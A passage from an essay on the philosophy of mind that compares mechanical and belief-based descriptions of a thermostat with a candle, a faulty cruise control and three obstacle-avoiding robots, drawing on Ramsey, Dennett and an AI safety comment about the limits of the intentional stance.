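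The philosopher William Ramsey argues that calling a state a representation should help explain what the system does. Most links in a causal chain depend on one thing and affect another, so that alone does not make a state a representation. For example, the tension in a bicycle's brake cable varies with the rider's grip, the brake responds to the tension, and the designer put the cable there for that purpose. One could say that the tension represents the grip, but "the cable pulls the brake" explains just as much.

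The governor's arms are hard to distinguish from the brake cable. Bechtel could reply that the cable's function is to transmit force and the arms' function is to register speed, but the arms also transmit force when they move the linkage that closes the valve. Robot B's stored layout meets Ramsey's demand more easily, because the steering rule finds a real gap only if the stored positions match the furniture's positions. An explanation of why Robot B gets across the room therefore has to mention the match.

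*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that a useful description in terms of beliefs should group together cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does cover them all. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so describing what it wants and thinks groups together only the cases that the mechanism already covers.

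### A candle beside the thermostat

Kennaway's exercise about a thermostat with a candle beside it is a simple problem on which to compare the descriptions. The heating comes on at 20 degrees and goes off at 21, the candle keeps the sensor five degrees warmer than the room, and it is 10 degrees outside.

In mechanical terms, the sensor is 5 degrees warmer than the room, so the heating comes on when the room falls to 15 degrees and goes off when it reaches 16.

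In model-based terms, the thermostat takes the room to be five degrees warmer than it is. It keeps the room at what it takes to be 20 to 21 degrees, so the real temperature is between 15 and 16. The mechanical description uses the same subtraction. The model-based description may be easier to remember, and it applies to any cause of the error, such as sunlight on the thermostat's case. But "the sensor reads five degrees too high" is just as short and general, and it doesn't suggest that the thermostat has beliefs.

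The mechanical description is also easier to extend. Suppose the room is at 21 degrees when someone lights the candle, and that for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, it cools by a quarter of a degree per hour. The time it takes to cool to 15 degrees is

4 × ln((21 − 10)/(15 − 10)) ≈ 3.2 hours,

so the heating stays off for more than three hours. If it were 17 degrees outside, the room would never cool to 15 and the heating would never come on. Someone who prefers the model-based description needs the same facts about heat loss to get these answers, and after that has no further use for the claim about what the thermostat takes the temperature to be.

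That claim can also mislead. A person who thought the room was at 26 degrees would start to doubt the thermometer if they saw everyone putting on coats, but the thermostat will repeat the same error every evening that someone lights the candle.

Describing a device by its goal can be more helpful. In another of Kennaway's exercises, a driver sets the cruise control to 50 miles per hour, but the switch that should turn it off during braking has failed. The driver brakes gently. We can work out mechanically that the car slows slightly, the controller opens the throttle, and the accelerator pedal goes down. But anyone who thinks of the cruise control as trying to hold 50 can see at once that it will work against the brake, as it would against a hill or a headwind. This shortcut attributes a target to the device, but no view of what is slowing the car.

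### Predicting the three robots

A harder comparison uses the three robots, each driving at half a metre per second. In one test, someone covers each robot's sensors for two seconds, during which it travels a metre. (Robot A has no camera, only two distance sensors.) In the other, someone slides a wall one metre closer to the robot from behind.

| | Sensors covered for two seconds | Wall behind the robot moves closer |
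|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Goes straight or turns, depending on what the covered sensors read | No effect |
| Robot B | Depends on how its steering rule treats unknown space | No effect until it turns round |
| Robot C | Carries on with its planned route | Drives as if the wall had not moved |

To predict what Robot A will do under a cloth, one has to know what its sensors read. If both give the same reading, the robot goes straight ahead. If the left one reads two centimetres and the right one three, it turns right until someone removes the cloth. An observer who said that Robot A "takes itself to be surrounded" might expect it to stop or back away, but it has no rule for doing either. The wall behind it makes no difference because neither sensor faces backwards.

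Robot B's layout is useful while the camera works. An observer can say that the robot takes the widest gap to be on the left of the table, and can predict from this where it will go without tracing pixels. But if the camera sends only black images, there is nothing to match, and because Robot B discards its grid whenever it moves, every cell in the new grid has a 0.5 probability of being occupied. If the steering rule treats a cell as free when that probability is below 0.6, the whole room will count as one wide gap, and the robot will probably go straight on. If the limit is 0.4, there will be no gap at all, and the robot will do whatever its designer specified for that case.

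Robot B "doesn't know what is ahead" during those two seconds, but the observer can't predict from this which of these things will happen. The robot has no record of the gap it found, yet the model-based description could lead someone to expect it to keep heading there, because it had a detailed layout a moment ago. When the wall moves, Robot B also has no outdated record of its position. It computes the new position the next time its camera faces that way.

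The model-based description saves an observer the most work with Robot C. The robot plans from its stored layout, so covering its camera while it is standing still and planning changes nothing. If the camera is covered while it is driving a route that goes half a metre forward and then left round an armchair, it will make the turn without seeing the chair. Suppose its layout has 10,000 cells and it tests 50 routes of 20 steps each. Repeating its calculation would take 50 × 20 × 10,000 = 10 million cell updates. An observer can instead look at the room, find the shortest clear route, and expect Robot C to take it.

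The moving wall gives a similar result. Suppose Robot C faces a wall 1.2 metres away and plans to turn round, reverse 80 centimetres to clear a table, and then drive to the door. After it turns, someone slides the wall a metre closer. Robot C will hit the wall after reversing 20 centimetres. The description "it takes the wall to be where it was" is enough to predict this collision, and would be enough to predict what happens on any other route near the wall.

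The model-based description also helps explain which changes matter. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. Similarly, repainting an armchair changes thousands of numbers in Robot C's images but probably not the robot's route, whereas moving the chair 30 centimetres may change the route completely. A list of pixel values would not make this difference obvious.

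However, these predictions assume that Robot C has no rule that stops its wheels when the camera goes dark or something touches its bumper. Many engineers would add such a rule. An observer who knows only how Robot C represents the room's layout can't tell whether it has one, and would have to check the program or test the robot.

Errors in the layout cause another problem for the model-based description. Dennett's first rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that a system believes the relevant truths that its experience has made available. He treats false beliefs as exceptions that need a special explanation. By this rule, Robot C should take a wall three metres away to be three metres away. But if the wall has the striped wallpaper that caused trouble for Robot B, the layout may put it at four metres, and the robot may plan a route straight into it. To find out why, someone has to look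 at the mechanism and notice that it has paired the wrong stripes. After that, the model-based description becomes useful again, because "it takes the wall to be four metres away" predicts what the robot will do on every route towards that wall. It also shows that the fault to repair is in the layout, not in the planner, though the repairer still needs the mechanical description to fix the matching of the two images.

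An observer who relies on the intentional stance therefore has less reason to trust their predictions when conditions are new. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that even if the stance has reliably predicted an AI system's behaviour so far, this does not explain why it should keep doing so in a very different setting. Explaining that, he argues, requires something else, such as details of how the system works. In reply, jbkjr agrees that the stance is not enough by itself, but still thinks it captures what people mean by an agent.

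Such a prediction can fail for Robot C. Someone who had watched it drive round furniture for a month might reasonably say that it knows where obstacles are and avoids them. They might then expect it to avoid a rolling ball too, but its transition model covers only its own moves, so it can't predict where the ball will go.
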